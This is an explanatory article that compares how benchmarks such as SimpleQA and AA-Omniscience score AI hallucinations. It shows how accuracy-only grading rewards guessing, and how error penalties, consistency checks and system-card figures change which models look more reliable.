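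The ten tests are a small sample, chosen for their influence, and some have little to do with factual recall. A failed attempt to repair a program, for example, isn't a false statement about the world. Some tests outside the headline rankings reward admitting ignorance. One safety leaderboard includes BBQ, a test of social bias in which the right answer to many questions is that the text doesn't give enough information.

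### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

A comparison of two small OpenAI models shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. Kalai and colleagues took the first three rows of the table from the GPT-5 system card, the report OpenAI published with the model. The other rows are derived from those three.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
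| Errors as a share of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |
| Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 point | −51 | −4 |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it made almost three times as many errors. A penalty of only 0.05 points per error would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. At a penalty of 1 point, both models score below zero, so they do worse than a program that always declines, which scores zero. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, so at that penalty it should have declined even more often.

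Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, a public implementation of the test, also reports an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If $c$ is the accuracy and $a$ the share attempted,

$$F = \frac{2c}{1+a}$$

The F-score is 24% for o4-mini and 30% for GPT-5-thinking-mini, so it ranks the more careful model first. It still encourages a good deal of guessing, because an extra guess raises a model's F-score whenever its chance of being right is above half the current score. For GPT-5-thinking-mini, that threshold is only 15%.

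The people who assembled SimpleQA chose questions that were difficult for GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, so o4-mini's 75% error share doesn't measure how often it is wrong in ordinary conversations. In a later revision, Google removed near-duplicates, corrected answers, and partly filtered the questions for difficulty against three newer models. OpenAI's table doesn't show whether its two models could search the web, but their accuracy of less than 25% on questions with published answers suggests that they relied on memory.

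The wording of a test's prompt can also affect how many errors a model makes. Epoch AI, a research institute, adds an instruction that discourages models from declining to answer. It begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and states that wrong answers carry no penalty. This is a sensible way to measure a model's factual knowledge, but the resulting errors are weak evidence of how the same model behaves when it is free to decline.

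### The open-rubric experiment

The Nature version of the work by Kalai and colleagues adds an experiment with what they call an open rubric, meaning that the prompt states the penalty for an error. According to the guide to the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the team put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The open rubric set the penalty at 0, 1, 3 or 9 points. With the closed rubric, the models saw only the question, and the team scored those answers at each penalty. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

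The team also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. They asked a model the same question twice and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the two attempts disagreed. This should catch most guesses at the schoolteacher's birthday, because two random dates match only once in 365 pairs. It also loses some correct answers, because a model that is right 60% of the time is right on both attempts only 36% of the time.

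The penalty changes the value of this check. Suppose a model firmly knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and picks at random from ten possible answers for each of the others. Without the check, it averages 55 right and 45 wrong. With the check, it averages 50.5 right and 4.5 wrong, and declines 45.

| Penalty for an error | Score without the check | Score with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 50.5 |
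| 1 | 10 | 46 |
| 3 | −80 | 37 |
| 9 | −350 | 10 |

In the experiment, too, the check reduced both errors and accuracy. Grading on accuracy alone therefore favored the models without the check, while a stated penalty for errors could favor the models with it. A developer who found a way to prevent some hallucinations would see the model's score fall on an ordinary leaderboard but rise on one with an open rubric.

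The check can miss errors that a model makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, both attempts will contain it in about 90% of cases. Orgad and colleagues found that these stable errors, which often have a high answer probability, are also the hardest to detect from hidden states.

The experiment compared finished models and one addition to them, without training any model on open-rubric scores. It can therefore show that the scoring rule changes which version looks better, but not that developers would build models with fewer hallucinations if leaderboards changed their rules, which is the central hope behind the proposal. Cost is unlikely to prevent such tests, since the whole experiment used about $2,780 worth of model calls.

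### Current rates on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, allows a more recent comparison. Its current version, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 open-ended questions on business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. The models answer without tools, so they can't search the web.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports accuracy, a net score and a hallucination rate. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each error carries a 1-point penalty. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, including those answered partly correctly. The company's summary gives two of these measures for each of the two models below, and the third can be calculated from the definitions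 to within a few points.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Declined or partly right | about 37% | about 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy. When Carbon attempts a full answer, it is wrong about one time in 14, compared with about one in four for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 would rank above Carbon for a user who considers a wrong answer less than about half as bad as a right one is good.

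Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score isn't among the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The test's three measures therefore have three different leaders, two from Google and one from Anthropic.

The current rates are much better than those of a year earlier. Of the leading models Artificial Analysis (2025) described when it launched the test in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, with Gemini 3 Pro leading at 13.

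Progress has been uneven, though. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, with 57%, but only third on net score, with 20. Those figures imply that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer very few. Scores from different versions of the test aren't directly comparable, because the October version dropped questions that had become too easy, and that alone lowers most models' scores. Memorized test questions probably don't explain the high scores, since the models did about equally well on the public questions and on those the company keeps private.

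Artificial Analysis has also done roughly what Kalai and colleagues asked for and put an error penalty into a widely used overall ranking. Its Intelligence Index combines nine tests. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and the hallucination rate, subtracted from one, makes up another 5%. If $c$ is a model's accuracy and $h$ its hallucination rate, a guess that replaces "I don't know" raises the total only if its chance of being right is above

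$$\frac{1}{2(1-c) + (1-h)}$$

For Carbon this threshold is about 58%, so the index discourages it from guessing wildly. For Fable 5.1 the threshold is about 100%, which is odd, because its total would hardly change even if it learned the correct answer to a question it used to decline. A higher hallucination rate would offset the gain in accuracy, for the same reason that Chatbot B's rate rose when it learned new facts. Measuring errors as a share of all questions would avoid this.

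### What developers report

Developers publish their models' error rates in system cards, but they often change the tests, so trends are hard to follow. OpenAI's April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini used PersonQA, a set of questions on public facts about people. The older o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%. For o3, the figures were 59% and 33%, and for o4-mini they were 36% and 48%.

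Many people took this as a sign that newer reasoning models were less truthful. If both figures are shares of all questions, o1 declined 37% of the questions and o3 only 8%. o3's share of right answers was then 12 percentage points higher than o1's, and its share of wrong answers was 17 percentage points higher, mostly because it answered far more often. On a test that counts only right answers, o3 would score clearly higher. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o3 would score 26 and o1 would score 31.

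Later OpenAI cards also report error rates in conversations that resemble ordinary use. Aigazine, a news site and a weaker source than the card, reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. A grading model with web access checked the claims.

The two figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking measure errors in the same conversations, one per claim and the other per response. If errors were independent and all major, a response with about seven claims would have a 5.8% chance of containing one. Both rates are far below those from SimpleQA, partly because everyday replies contain many claims that are easy to get right, whereas SimpleQA's questions were selected because models tend to get them wrong.

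Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview includes ECLeKTic, a test of factual knowledge across languages. A summary of the card, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, gives 12.1% wrong answers and 55.2% "unsure", which leaves about 33% right. Of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, it therefore got about 18% wrong and said it was unsure about the rest. The summary calls the model well calibrated on this basis, but the figures don't establish that because they include no measure of confidence. They do show that the model tended to admit doubt rather than guess on this test.

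The same card reports that Mythos Preview rejected false premises in 80.0% of cases, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made this test harder since earlier cards but kept its name, so the figures can't be compared with older ones.

### Why a product's error rate doesn't point to a training stage

Accuracy and the hallucination rate each reflect both pre-training and post-training. Accuracy depends heavily on what a model learned in pre-training, and willingness to decline depends heavily on later training. But training a model to decline also lowers its accuracy, because it then declines some questions it would have answered correctly. Facts added in pre-training can also raise the hallucination rate, as they did for Chatbot B.

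Commercial models also differ in too many ways for a ranking to show why one is more accurate than another. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy when AA-Omniscience launched, and Artificial Analysis suggested that the model's size might be the reason, since Elon Musk had said it had 3 trillion parameters. That is plausible, because larger models tend to retain more facts. But Grok 4 presumably also differed from its competitors in its training text, rewards and reasoning settings, any of which could have affected its accuracy.

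The two models in OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison come closer to a fair test, because their accuracy was almost the same but one declined to answer far more often. A change in post-training is the most likely explanation. The 49-point gap between their error shares is similar to the gaps that Wei and colleagues produced by changing only the reward for declining. However, the OpenAI models may differ in base model, size and training text, so this similarity does not prove that post-training caused the gap.

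A score can also depend on choices developers make after training. On the September list, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at one reasoning setting and 43 at a higher one. It also labeled one configuration of Claude Fable 5 with "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which suggests that a second model could answer in place of the first. If so, the score measures a combination of two models with separate training histories.

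To trace an error rate to a stage of training, a developer would have to test the base model and the copies saved after each post-training step, as researchers have done with open models such as Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. The published error rates for Gemini 4, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 describe only the finished products.
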